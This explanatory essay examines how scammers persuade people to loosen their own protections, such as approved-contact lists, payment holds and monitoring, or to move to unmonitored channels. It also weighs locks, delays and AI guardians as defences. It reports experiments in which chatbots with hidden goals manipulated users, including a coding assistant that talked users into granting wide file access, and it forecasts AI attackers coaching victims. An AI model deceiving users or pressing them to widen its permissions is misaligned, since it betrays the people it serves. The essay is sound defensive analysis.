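# Persuading people to switch off their own protection, and what locks and delays can do about it

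## What does it mean to attack a person's settings instead of their decisions?

Manipulation is influence that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, whereas honest persuasion relies on sound argument. A guardian is software, often an AI system, that screens a person's contacts, messages or actions to protect them from manipulation. A manipulator can try to get the harmful decision, usually a payment, despite the guardian. Or they can first ask the person to change what the guardian does, by letting a new contact through, shortening a waiting period, or moving the conversation to an app the guardian does not cover. They can then seek the harmful decision later, when the person has less protection.

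### Guardians, and defences that do not depend on winning an argument

Simple guardians are already on the market. Scam Detection, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, analyses calls on the phone itself and shows a warning if the caller's speech matches common fraud patterns. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the company is extending it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States, and a related feature checks text conversations in the Google Messages app. A blunter option is the RAZ Memory Cell Phone, a handset for people with memory problems. According to Verizon's *Phone scams targeting older Americans are getting harder to spot*, a caregiver manages its contact list through a remote app and can set the phone to ring only for people on that list.

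More ambitious designs have been proposed. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) outlines an always-on "guardian angel" for mail, chat and phone that would escalate from a subtle visual cue to questions, explicit warnings and, optionally, a message to a trusted third party. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes a model trained to imitate one user's values, which would, among other jobs, screen all of that user's messages for sophisticated attacks. The proposal was partly motivated by Gwern's great-aunt, whose voicemail he kept finding full. Her daughter eventually explained that this was deliberate. There were too many phone scams, and the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls, so she screened everything through her daughter.

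The great-aunt had set up a structural defence, meaning a protection that works by limiting contact, speed or channels, whether or not the person sees through the deception. She does not have to recognise a scam call if her daughter deals with it first. A Scam Detection warning is advice, and it helps only if the user gives it more weight than she gives the voice on the line. (Forethought's note prefers advice. It counts tools that constrain people's choices among the "fallen angels".)

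A guardian that only advises the user may lose the argument to a more persuasive attacker, even when the guardian is right. The case for structural defences starts from this weakness. One reason to expect attackers to be more persuasive is that they can use larger models. Scam Detection on recent Pixel phones runs on Gemini Nano, a model small enough for the handset, and Google's *Use Scam Detection* presents this on-device processing as a privacy measure. Attackers can use models too large to fit on a phone. Gwern is more hopeful, and expects guardians to keep up through regular upgrades and an advantage he thinks defenders have.

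The experiments so far only partly support the argument. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people talk with a chatbot to decide whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to pitch to a board, and how much file access to give a coding assistant. In half of the conversations the chatbot had a hidden goal, and without protection the user's decision matched that goal 65.4% of the time. When a second model (the "warden") monitored the conversation and privately advised the user, the rate fell to 30.4%, even though the warden was a weaker model than the chatbot. In simulations with AI models standing in for the users, the weakest wardens cut the chatbot's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the chatbot cut it only slightly further, to 10.8%.

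So a weaker guardian can still offer some protection. However, the conversations with people lasted about ten turns, and only the user saw the warden's advice, so the adversary had little opening to argue against it. Nearly a third of the attempts still worked. When the chatbot was honest, having a warden led users to make the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a less encouraging test of several designs of warning about manipulative chatbot behaviour, with 150 participants. Only one design significantly reduced compliance with the manipulative recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. An exploratory analysis also suggested that recognising manipulation and resisting it do not always go together. If that holds up, it is probably a better reason for structural defences than the warnings' limited effect. A more capable guardian might produce more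 convincing warnings, but this would do less for a person who believes the warning and complies anyway. A mandatory delay would keep her payment in the account until the next day, whatever she believed.

### Maureen's three protections

Suppose a woman called Maureen has a guardian with three protections. It lets calls and messages through only from contacts she has approved. It holds every payment to a new payee for 24 hours, during which she can cancel it. And it monitors one messaging app, the one she uses most, for signs of manipulation.

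Maureen is invented, but her protections resemble real ones. The RAZ phone has the approved list, and Google Messages has the monitoring. Suncorp Bank (2025), an Australian bank, announced that from 18 March 2025 it would hold higher-risk fast payments for 24 hours and notify the customer, who can cancel. Suncorp Bank's *What is Payment on Hold?* gives certain payments to new payees as an example of what the bank may hold.

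Each of Maureen's protections depends on a protective setting, a choice stored in a device, account or guardian that determines how strict a structural defence is. Loosening a setting makes it protect less, and tightening does the reverse. Maureen loosens a setting if she adds a name to her approved list or cuts the hold from 24 hours to one.

The unlock path is the full procedure by which someone can loosen a protective setting, including recovery and help-desk routes. It can be very short. A user can turn off Scam Detection for a particular call from the in-call menu while the scammer is still talking to her. The path can also include routes that the settings page doesn't show. If Maureen's guardian requires a passcode before it changes anything, but a support agent will reset the passcode over the phone, then the support line is part of the unlock path, and the setting is only as hard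 to loosen as the easiest route makes it.

Designers can make a protection harder to switch off by adding friction, which means steps, waits or checks that make an action slower or harder without forbidding it. Examples include a confirmation screen, a second password or a short questionnaire. A cooling-off delay is a kind of friction in which a change takes effect only after a fixed wait, and the user can cancel the request during that time. Maureen's hold on payments also lasts a fixed time and allows her to cancel, but it delays only payments, not a request to remove the hold itself. Unless her guardian puts a cooling-off delay on that request as well, she can remove a 24-hour protection in a few seconds.

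A lock is a protective setting that a user cannot loosen immediately just by asking. Singapore's major banks have operated one since 15 October 2025. According to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, if more than half of an account balance of at least S$50,000 goes out within 24 hours, the bank rejects the transfers or holds them for 24 hours, and customers cannot opt out. The Association of Banks in Singapore says that, for their safety, customers also cannot approve particular recipients in advance to avoid the hold. The key holder is the person or mechanism that determines when a lock can open. For a held transfer in Singapore, it is a clock. On a RAZ phone whose caregiver controls the contact list, it is the caregiver.

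Maureen has no key holder. She chose her protections herself and can loosen any of them alone at any time. Much consumer software works this way.

### Three moves against her

An attacker who wants Maureen's money but cannot get past these protections has three options, each of which is to ask her for something.

One way to attack a person's settings is to get a contact approved. The request has to reach the person by a route outside the guardian's control, such as a letter or a mutual acquaintance, but it has to succeed only once, because an approval covers every later call and message from that contact. Approval may also end monitoring as well as the block. Google never applies Scam Detection to calls with a user's contacts, so on a phone that works this way, saving a number as a contact stops the monitoring of calls from that number.

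An attacker can also try to get the hold reduced. Maureen might shorten it for all payments, exempt one payee, or turn it off for an afternoon. She gives up the day in which she could have mentioned the payment to a friend or had second thoughts.

The remaining move is to get Maureen onto another app, which requires no change to her settings. Her approved list and 24-hour hold stay as they were, and monitoring continues on the original app, but the important conversation now takes place elsewhere. A cooling-off delay or a lock on her settings would not help, because she never asks to loosen them. This move belongs with the other two because Maureen still chooses to put the attacker where the protection does not reach.

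None of the three actions costs her money at the time. People often add contacts and install apps for good reasons, and a guardian or sensible friend who objected every time would soon be a nuisance. The loss comes at a later step, and by then the defence that should have caught it is weaker or somewhere else.

Real attackers ask for such changes. Kleidermacher (2025) reports in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* that Google found phone scammers often try to trick people into changing default security settings or granting an app elevated permissions. Android now blocks some of these changes during calls with strangers. An AI system can make the same kind of request. In Wachowiak and colleagues' file-access conversations, the adversarial coding assistant had the hidden goal of getting permission to read and write in the user's whole home directory. The warden cut its success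 rate by 39 percentage points, so without a warden it must have succeeded at least 39% of the time. The participants were paid to play a role and none of their own files were at stake, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do on their own machines, but it shows that a current model can get a permission loosened by conversation alone.

### The authorised user makes the change

Credential theft and hacking also defeat protective settings, but they work differently. A thief with Maureen's password logs in as her and deletes the hold. A hacker exploits a flaw in the guardian and doesn't need her login. In the attack on her settings, Maureen makes the change herself, using her own phone and fingerprint, and the guardian works as designed.

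This affects the choice of defence because most account security consists of checking who is giving the instruction. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that since 1 July 2026 users of Singpass, the national digital identity, have been able to log in with a passkey, which replaces the password with a biometric or passcode check on the user's device. A passkey protects Maureen well against someone who has tricked her out of her password, but not against someone who has persuaded her to give the instruction herself, because the check correctly confirms that she is Maureen.

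The boundary is not always clear. The same brief describes phishing cases in which victims gave away one-time codes and scammers used them to add the victims' cards to a mobile wallet. This is credential theft because the scammers, not the deceived victims, used the victims' authority. Other attacks begin as one kind and end as the other. A person who grants a malicious app control of her phone at a caller's request has loosened a setting herself, but what the app does afterwards is hacking.

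In Singapore, at least, scammers usually get victims to send the money themselves. According to the Singapore Police Force, 80.8% of scams reported in the first half of 2026 involved such "self-effected transfers", up from 78.8% in the first half of 2025. In most cases, the scammers did not gain direct control of the victim's account.

The rise in share is less alarming because the number of cases with self-made transfers fell by about 12%, while all other cases fell by about 22%. These percentages are calculated from the shares and the total number of scam cases, which fell from 19,644 to 16,821. One explanation is that defences against account takeover are improving faster than defences against persuasion. But the mix of scams also changed, and that alone could have raised the share. E-commerce scams, in which a buyer typically pays a seller who never delivers, rose by 19.3%.

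The 80.8% figure does not measure how often victims changed a setting first, and Kleidermacher gives no number for "often". In many cases there was probably nothing to change. E-commerce scams made up almost a quarter of the total, and a buyer who puts down a deposit on trading cards seldom faces a protection that would block the payment. The Singapore banks' lock cannot have mattered in most cases either, because only transfers of more than S$25,000 trigger it and 78.4% of cases involved losses below S$10,000. The 80.8% is also not an upper limit on attacks of this kind, since a victim who disables a protection and lets in a malicious app may lose money through a transfer she did not make.

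## How do attackers talk people into weakening their own protection?

A scammer who wants Maureen to loosen a setting needs a story in which that makes sense. The stories vary far more than the requests, most of which are to raise a limit, turn off a scanner, click through a warning, give an app wider permissions, or approve a contact, payee or device.

### What each change is worth to the attacker

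A single approval can give an attacker lasting access to a victim's money. In September 2026 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, warned of scammers who link a victim's payment card to a mobile wallet on the scammer's phone. According to The Standard's *HKMA alerts public to rising scams involving unauthorized mobile wallet card binding*, they pose as merchants or other organisations and collect the card number and PIN on the pretext of a refund or compensation. The stolen details are not enough to link the card, because the bank also asks the cardholder to approve the link in her banking app or by text message. The scammers persuade her to approve it, and can then make contactless payments with her card without asking her for anything more. HK01's *銀行發現400宗非接觸式流動支付服務騙案 金管局接獲報告籲提防* gives a preliminary count of about 400 recent cases at the main retail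 banks.

A higher transfer limit lets the attacker take more before anyone notices. He might tell Maureen to raise hers because a refund or an investment is too large for it. *妥善保護數碼身分*, a column in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, describes a gang that used fake job advertisements to get people to hand over their accounts with the government's online identity service. Criminals use such accounts to upgrade linked payment accounts and raise their transfer limits, and this gang laundered more than HK$113 million. The scheme shows that higher limits are useful to criminals, but because the criminals raise the limits themselves, it doesn't show how readily people do so when asked.

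Wide permissions can give the attacker control of a device or an account. Android's accessibility permission lets apps help people with disabilities, for example by reading the screen aloud or tapping buttons for them. Kleidermacher warns that a malicious app with this permission can take control of the phone and steal banking information. Online accounts have a similar consent screen, where the user can let an outside app into her mail or files. Microsoft (2025) notes in its *Digital Defense Report* that this access bypasses multifactor authentication and survives a password reset. The attacker usually tells the victim that she has to grant the permission to make something work. In *PP3D*, King, Ozen and colleagues (2025) describe web pages that show a fake video player behind the browser's real permission box, with a message that the video will play once the visitor clicks "Allow". Her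 click actually lets the site send her notifications.

Turning off a scanner helps to get a malicious app onto the phone. Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, checks apps from any source, and a caller can justify turning it off by claiming that it has mistaken a legitimate app for a dangerous one. Kleidermacher lists turning off Play Protect among three actions that Android now blocks during calls with strangers. The others are installing an app from outside Google's store for the first time and granting the accessibility permission. Together, the three actions let an attacker get a malicious app past the scanner and give it control of the phone.

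Clicking through a warning makes one exception to a protection setting without changing the setting. One exception is enough for an attacker if the file the user allowed can install malware that stays on the device.

### The reasons victims hear

Most of the reasons fall into four groups, though a good story often combines several.

Some attackers claim that the protection, or the device it runs on, is faulty. The pages that King and colleagues collected include "scareware", which tells visitors that their machine is infected with viruses. Microsoft describes a more elaborate version in which attackers flood an employee's inbox with email, then phone or message her posing as IT support, and get remote access to her computer. The flood presumably helps because the attackers are offering to fix a problem she can see. Claims like these are particularly hard for a guardian to counter, because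 they also give the user a reason to dismiss its warnings. If Maureen believes that her guardian is malfunctioning, each new alert will look to her like more evidence of the malfunction.

Attackers may also claim that the protection is blocking something urgent, such as a refund or an important document. Others create urgency through threats. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, reports that scammers threaten victims with financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a loved one. Such threats undermine delays by making waiting seem dangerous. Protection does sometimes get in the way. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, the warden made users' choices somewhat worse when the chatbot was honest. A user who has experienced false alarms therefore has some reason to believe the next person who blames the software.

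An attacker who claims authority says that a bank, an employer or the police require the change. Maureen then has to decide whether she is allowed to refuse, rather than whether the change is wise. Kleidermacher reports that scammers who get victims to share their screens often impersonate banks and government agencies. A claim of authority is probably the easiest of the four kinds of reason to check, because she can hang up and ring the bank on a number she already has, so a caller has good reason to keep her on the line.

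The last kind of story presents the change as a formality, such as a routine check or an update. The attacker only has to convince Maureen that the change needs no thought, not that it is a good idea. The Hong Kong victims may have thought that approving the card link was the final step in getting their refund. A confirmation screen is probably weak protection against this story because it looks like part of the formality.

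### Why a small technical request is easier to grant

Maureen knows what it means to send her savings to a stranger, but she is much less likely to know what an accessibility permission does. The less she understands a request, the more she has to rely on the attacker's explanation of it.

Technical requests also avoid the things people have learned to guard. Advice about scams concentrates on money, passwords and one-time codes, and a request for a permission mentions none of these. Microsoft says consent screens "look legitimate and seem benign because they don't ask for credentials". Often the screen is a genuine one supplied by the browser or phone, and the attacker has to invent only the reason for clicking.

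Some security software has the same blind spot. King and colleagues gathered 7,149 pages from 84 campaigns that tried to get visitors to do something unsafe. They argue that phishing detectors are poorly suited to such pages because those detectors look for login boxes or imitations of known brands, which these pages don't need. Their own detector, which reads the text and images on the screen, caught more than 99% of the pages at a false-positive rate of 1%, and more than 97% of new pages collected months after training. This is encouraging for guardians, but a 1% false-positive rate would still mean frequent false alarms in ordinary browsing, which would make it easier to believe an attacker who says the protection is faulty.

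None of this evidence directly measures how much more readily people grant a permission than make a payment. Attackers may ask for permissions simply because they need the access. These attacks are also not always common. In alerts from April to June 2025, Microsoft attributed only 0.0005% of identity attacks to "consent phishing", in which the attacker gets someone to approve a malicious app, and more than 97% to automated attempts to guess passwords. But the attacks that are easiest to repeat dominate such counts, and a password-guessing program can make millions of failed attempts.

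### Callers who stay on the line

An attacker may need several steps to get from a small request to control of a phone, and the victim may see a warning at each one. Forsythe describes how phone scammers stay on the line and coach the victim through bypassing warnings and disabling settings before she has had a chance to think or ask for help.

Coaching works against warnings partly because their wording is fixed. A caller who has seen a warning before can describe it to the victim before it appears and give her a reason to ignore it. If she is sharing her screen, he can also see where she hesitates. Kleidermacher describes callers using screen sharing to guide people through transfers in their banking apps. Staying on the call also keeps the victim from talking to her bank or her family.

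Forsythe doesn't say how many such calls there are. He also had a reason to stress the danger, because he was explaining why Android would make it harder to install apps from unverified developers. Still, his account fits HK01's report that scammers in the Hong Kong cases taught victims step by step how to enter their card details.

### What happened when Microsoft removed a button

Microsoft's decision in 2022 to block macros gives a rare before-and-after measurement. A macro is a small program inside an Office document, and criminals used macros to install malicious software. Before the change, Office showed a warning with a button that enabled macros, so attackers needed a story that would persuade the recipient to click once. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, the usual story was that the document was important and the recipient had to enable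 macros to view it.

Microsoft announced on 7 February 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default (Kellie_msft, 2022, *Helping users stay safe*). Sophos quotes the main change, that users would "no longer be able to enable content with a click of a button". The new message instead has a "Learn More" button, which opens an article that explains the risks and how to enable the macros if the user needs them (Microsoft, *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*). So Microsoft kept a way to enable macros, but made it longer and put the warning at the start.

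Proofpoint, a security company that tracks malicious email, found that the use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using macros written in VBA, the main Office macro language, fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June (Dataconomy, 2022).

Attackers moved to other kinds of file. Security researchers call this displacement, meaning a move to another method, target or channel after one has been blocked. Campaigns that used container files, which hold other files inside them, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using container files rose from about 70 to close to 200. Campaigns using shortcut files rose by 1,675%, which probably reflects how rare they had been. On a rough count, VBA and container campaigns together rose from about 140 to a little over 200, though some campaigns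 may fall into both groups.

Attackers used containers partly because they could bring back the button that let users enable macros. Windows labels files that come from the internet, and Microsoft had changed Office to block macros in documents with that label. The container had the label but the document inside it did not, so Office still let the user enable the macros.

The fall in macro use came before Microsoft's default block on VBA macros was firmly in place. Proofpoint's figures end in June 2022, and Microsoft withdrew the block in early July after users complained. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*, it was then due to start again on 27 July. Proofpoint reads the fall as a response to Microsoft's announcements, including an earlier one in October 2021 about an older type of Excel macro. Some of the movement was noise, such as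 a March spike in the older Excel macros caused by a single group, the one behind the Emotet malware. But more than half of the 15 tracked groups that used one common container format took it up after January 2022, which suggests a broad shift rather than a change by one group.

These figures count campaigns, not victims, so they cannot show whether fewer people had their computers infected. They do show that many attackers valued the one-click button so much that they changed methods when they expected to lose it. For a guardian, this is a fairly strong argument against putting "allow anyway" next to a warning, but much weaker evidence that removing the button would reduce total harm.

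### ClickFix: getting the user to do it by hand

Within about two years, attackers had found a request that didn't depend on such a button. In ClickFix attacks, fake web pages tell visitors to copy a command and run it with one of the computer's system tools. The technique appeared in late 2023 and early 2024, according to *Current ClickFix Threat Landscape Developments* from RH-ISAC, an information-sharing body for retail and hospitality companies. The pages imitate a CAPTCHA (the test that websites use to tell people from bots), a browser update notice or a meeting error. They tell the visitor either that something is broken or that she has to complete a formality.

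ClickFix is a borderline case of attacking a person's settings, because the user doesn't have to change any stored setting. Her scanner stays on, but she carries out by hand a step that the scanner might have stopped in an attachment. Cyber Daily's *ClickFix spear-phishing technique tops Q2 malware charts* (2026) quotes the security company ReliaQuest as saying that running a command through a trusted system tool bypasses defences based on files and email. SANS, a security training organisation, attributes the technique's success to users' trust and their unfamiliarity with what these tools do.

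ClickFix spread quickly. RH-ISAC reports that the security company ESET measured a 517% rise in ClickFix activity from late 2024, when the technique was barely a year old, into the first half of 2025. It also cites a Microsoft figure that ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in 2025 in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team saw how attackers first got in. SecurityBrief UK reports an analysis that attributed to ClickFix 14.9% of initial-access activity from March to May 2026 and nearly 28% of the activity aimed at evading defences.

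The 47% and 14.9% figures come from different samples and may count different things, so the drop does not mean that ClickFix declined. Figures can differ between samples even within one company. In the cases that Microsoft's incident-response team handled in its 2025 financial year, all social engineering (attacks that work by deceiving people) made up only 10% of the ways attackers got in, with phishing counted separately at 6%. Another company, Rapid7 (2026), found that in the first quarter of 2026 attackers got in more often by exploiting software flaws than by social engineering. It is safe to say that ClickFix became one of the main ways of delivering malicious software and still was in mid-2026, but estimates of its exact share vary by source.

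ClickFix has spread partly because it is easy to copy. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) identified five clusters of activity that used the same human-verification story, although their themes and infrastructure differed. The company describes ClickFix as a standardised template with a high return on investment.

A ClickFix page gives written instructions much like those a coaching caller gives by phone. It costs the attacker little per visitor, but it can't respond when a visitor hesitates. A human caller can respond, but only to one victim at a time. An AI system could plausibly respond to many victims at once and at low cost, so the evidence from human phone fraud may understate how widely attackers could use coaching. The same pretexts should work for AI attackers with little change, since none depends on a human telling the story. For now this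 is mostly a forecast. Microsoft expects attackers to use AI increasingly for social engineering, and suggests that AI-written lures may help explain a 32% rise in identity attacks in the first half of 2025. But if nearly all identity attacks are password guessing, that rise is poor evidence about persuasion.

### When the unlock procedure becomes the pretext

Attackers work around protections, as macros and ClickFix show, but they can also use a protection's name. Money Safe is a Hong Kong scheme in which customers lock part of their deposits. The bank releases the money only after a face-to-face anti-scam check, according to HKMA's *Retail banks fully launch Money Safe* (2025). All of the city's retail banks were due to offer the scheme by the end of 2025.

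Less than a year later, on 11 November 2026, 陳 (2026) reported in *金管局提醒提防偽冒「智安存」騙局* that the HKMA had warned of fraudsters posing as customer-service staff of financial institutions. They told people to transfer money to unlock funds that Money Safe was supposedly protecting. 信報's *金管局:解除智安存保護不涉任何費用* adds that the HKMA called the claims fake, referred the matter to the police and pointed out that releasing real Money Safe deposits never involves a payment. The HKMA was responding to enquiries from the public, so the warning is not evidence that many people paid.

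In this fraud, the victim's real Money Safe deposits stay locked, and she pays with other money. It may work even if she has no Money Safe deposit, as long as the scammer can convince her that protected funds somewhere belong to her. Fake investment platforms have used the same trick without naming a real protection. The Standard's *Woman loses over $20m in crypto romance scam* describes a woman who lost more than HK$20 million over two months in 2026. When she tried to withdraw her supposed investment, the scammer demanded security deposits and taxes first.

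This story is more believable now that money in Hong Kong banks sometimes does need unlocking. The story combines an official requirement, a formality and funds that are temporarily out of reach. Similarly, someone could tell Maureen that her guardian has frozen a payment and that she has to follow a special procedure to release it. If she has never released one, she has no genuine procedure to compare this with. The best time to explain how a lock opens, and what opening it will never require, is therefore when she sets it up.

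## What happens when the victim is persuaded to leave the protected channel?

Locks and delays on Maureen's settings don't help when an attacker persuades her to move to another app, because she never asks to loosen the settings. If she follows a man she has been chatting with to another app, their conversation on the monitored app stops. Her guardian can't tell whether they have moved or lost interest in each other.

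Money can leave in a similar way. Maureen's 24-hour hold does nothing if she takes out cash and hands it to a stranger.

### How often conversations move, and how early

Fraud specialists treat moving the victim to another channel as routine. Anna Rowe, co-founder of the fraud think tank LoveSaid, lists a quick push to leave the original platform first among five warning signs of romance fraud. She explains that encrypted chat apps make fraudsters harder to detect, and a phone number or email address lets them stay in contact. Which?'s *Men in their twenties hit hardest by romance fraud* quotes the stronger claim that criminals "will always aim" to get people off the site where they met.

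The available counts don't confirm that scammers always move victims to a messaging app. *Modus operandi and blockchain analysis of romance scams* (Lim, 2025) analysed 107 reports of romance scams involving cryptocurrency posted on a public website. Of these, 28 (26.2%) mentioned a move to a messaging app, which was WhatsApp in 16 cases. The true share is probably higher, because Lim counted reports that didn't mention a move as cases without one. Many reports lacked details, and 42.1% didn't identify the platform where contact began.

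Some scams start on a private messenger, so the victim has no protected channel to leave. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) examined accounts from 2,570 victims of investment frauds in which the scammer first builds a friendship or romance. The accounts mention WhatsApp 508 times and the dating app Tinder 95 times. But the study lists both as places where scammers made contact, so these numbers don't show how many victims moved from one to the other.

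There is better evidence that the move comes early. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors who had been made to work as scammers. The insiders described three stages: first contact, weeks or months of building trust, and then a fraudulent investment. Scammers encourage promising targets to switch to an encrypted app during the first stage, and give privacy as the reason. Lim cites earlier research which found that people often share phone numbers in less than a week, whereas scammers typically spend six to eight months building an emotional attachment. If both figures hold for the same scams, a guardian that covers only the dating app would monitor about a week of introductions and miss the later conversations about money.

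How much protection the victim loses by leaving depends on how good the monitoring was. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used safety filters, and the filters flagged none of them. The researchers attribute this mainly to the conversations looking harmless. General-purpose filters mainly check for explicit harms such as hate speech. A guardian built to recognise fraud might do better, but a platform that relies on general-purpose filters gives its users little protection against romance scams even if they stay.

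The conversation can also move from a public advertisement to a closed group. The Singapore Police Force describes a new trend in which scammers advertise free investment tips and invite people who respond into WhatsApp groups that pose as "investment learning communities". Some scammers pose as mentors and others as satisfied members. The victim loses the platform's monitoring, and the people in the group she might ask for a second opinion are part of the scam.

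### Cash, gold and cryptocurrency

In at least 131 cases in Singapore in 2025, victims handed gold bars to scammers, who had persuaded them to buy the gold for an "investigation" or an investment. According to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025*, the police think scammers are turning to gold to avoid stricter bank checks and better detection of mule accounts, which other people let scammers use to receive money.

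The 131 cases are about 0.4% of the scams reported that year, but their share of losses may be much larger. Some of the cases involved scammers impersonating government officials, a type of scam that cost victims S$72,229 on average. The police did not give a total value for the gold.

Gold is one of several physical routes. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* describes victims handing over cash, jewellery and luxury watches, or leaving them at an agreed place for collection. These handovers had already occurred in impersonation scams and were now appearing in investment scams too. They continued in the first half of 2026, when some victims also gave away their bank cards and PINs. The police published no count for that period, so it is unclear whether handovers are still becoming more common.

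Estonian banks have a similar problem. Sandra Horma, head of fraud prevention at the Estonian Banking Association, says in ERR News' *Estonia allows banks to suspend suspicious payments to combat internet fraud* that cash withdrawals in fraud cases began rising significantly in 2026, though she gives no figures. She also says it was "very difficult to do anything at bank branches". Some customers said they had to sell their apartments because they were moving to Russia for medical treatment. The rise in withdrawals looks like displacement, but the new power to suspend payments can't have caused it, because the banks had not yet begun to use that power.

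Victims can use cryptocurrency to move money where their bank can't see it. In some Singapore cases, scammers told victims to open a cryptocurrency account, fund it from their bank, buy cryptocurrency and send it on. The bank sees only the first transfer, which goes to an account the victim opened herself. Maureen's hold would delay her first payment to a cryptocurrency exchange, because the exchange is a new payee, but not later ones.

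Physical handovers are harder for the scammer. Someone has to collect the gold, and the police can arrest that person. The victim has to visit a bank or a dealer, where an employee might ask questions. This also limits AI attackers, which can conduct the conversation but still need people to collect the gold.

### Do attackers always find another way?

The Singapore Police Force reports that scam losses in the first half of 2026 were 17.9% lower than a year earlier, and that cryptocurrency losses were 43.0% lower. Total losses would not have fallen if every blocked attack had succeeded by another route.

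The cryptocurrency figure covers only cryptocurrency that left a victim's own account or wallet. It excludes bank transfers to fake cryptocurrency platforms, so it would fall if scammers switched to asking for bank transfers. But all other losses also fell, by about 10%, so such a switch can't explain the whole decline.

Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year gives a rough figure for the second half, though the police may have revised some numbers between reports.

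| Losses in Singapore (S$ million) | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | 500.2 | 412.9 | 410.6 |
| Cryptocurrency | 114.9 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| Business email fraud | 19.5 | 15.8 | 57.3 |
| All scams except business email fraud | 480.7 | 397.1 | 353.3 |

Almost all of the fall in total losses, and in cryptocurrency losses, had happened by the second half of 2025. The major banks' lock on large transfers began in October, about halfway through that period. If the lock had greatly reduced total losses, they should have been clearly lower in the first half of 2026 than in the months before, and they were not.

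The total may hide some progress, however. Business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into paying the wrong account, nearly tripled from a year earlier. Excluding it, losses fell by another 11% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some scammers may have switched from individuals to companies, but losses from business email fraud also vary widely from year to year, falling from S$88.5 million in 2024 to S$35.3 million in 2025.

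The decline was also uneven. Average losses among victims aged 65 and over rose from S$35,374 to S$42,347. Based on these averages, the number of cases and older people's share of victims, their total losses seem to have hardly changed, at a little over S$100 million in the first half of each year. Older people are also the largest age group among victims of official-impersonation scams, in which victims often hand over cash or valuables.

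The decline is hard to attribute to any single measure. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Singapore also introduced caning for scammers, restricted the accounts of suspected money mules, limited the number of SIM cards a person can hold and ordered technology companies to act against impersonation. The police say only that their work on cryptocurrency, including a new tracing team, "may have made an impact". Singapore's figures also do not show whether the scammers, who are mostly overseas, turned to victims in other countries.

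Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in crimes such as burglary and street drug dealing. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations contained more than 570 checks for side effects. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26% of the checks found signs of displacement, and 27% found a diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in crime that the measure had not directly targeted.

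The 26% is the share of checks that found evidence "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* puts it. It is not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. Only 13 studies let the review examine how much crime moved. In those, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

A later review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reached a similar conclusion about policing concentrated in small areas. It found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefits was more likely.

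This is good evidence that displacement doesn't always happen, but it may not apply well to online fraud. Nearly half of the checks in the 2009 review were for crime moving to another place. Only 49 were for a change of method, the closest equivalent to moving a victim from bank transfers to gold, and 22% of those found one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that studies can miss displacement when offenders switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. In an encouraging case closer to the subject, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, with no evidence of a move to the other crimes that researchers considered.

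The explanations for incomplete displacement also apply less well to organised scammers. Offenders often fail to switch methods because they know few, prefer familiar ones and need time to learn others. Career criminals motivated by money are more likely to make the effort. The scam companies in Gressel and colleagues' study are much more like career criminals than opportunistic shoplifters, because they have playbooks, formal training and technical teams. An AI attacker could probably switch even faster, because a model that can tell one story convincingly can usually tell another with little preparation. When Microsoft moved to block macros, malicious email campaigns using container files grew by more than macro campaigns shrank, so displacement online can be close to complete.

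### When a leaky defence is still worth having

A defence can be worthwhile even if some attackers get around it. Its value depends on how many blocked attacks succeed by another route and how much more harm they do there.

Suppose a hold stops 100 fraudulent payments of £5,000 each, but 30 of the victims later hand over cash instead. If they also lose £5,000 each, the hold stops £500,000 of losses but £150,000 is lost in cash, so it saves £350,000 overall. The hold would increase total losses only if the average cash handover exceeded about £16,700.

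More generally, a defence reduces total losses if *d × M* is less than *L*. Here *d* is the share of blocked attacks that succeed by another route, *M* is the average loss on that route, and *L* is the average loss a blocked attack would have caused.

*M* should include the chance of getting the money back. In the first half of 2026 the Singapore police froze S$97.7 million of stolen money in bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, equal to nearly a quarter of reported losses. They can't freeze gold bars, so a defence that pushes victims from bank transfers to gold could make each remaining loss worse, even if the amounts stay the same.

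None of the sources on Singapore or Estonia gives a value for *d*. To estimate it, a bank would have to follow up customers whose payments it had stopped and find out whether they later lost money in another way. Counting only blocked payments treats *d* as zero and exaggerates the benefit.

### What a guardian can do about exits

The simplest option is for a guardian to look for invitations to move, such as a phone number, a link to another messenger or a suggestion to talk elsewhere, and tell Maureen that it can't protect her there. Such invitations are easier to recognise than false affection. They are also common in honest conversations, so a guardian that treated every one as an attack would mostly be wrong, and a brief notice seems about right.

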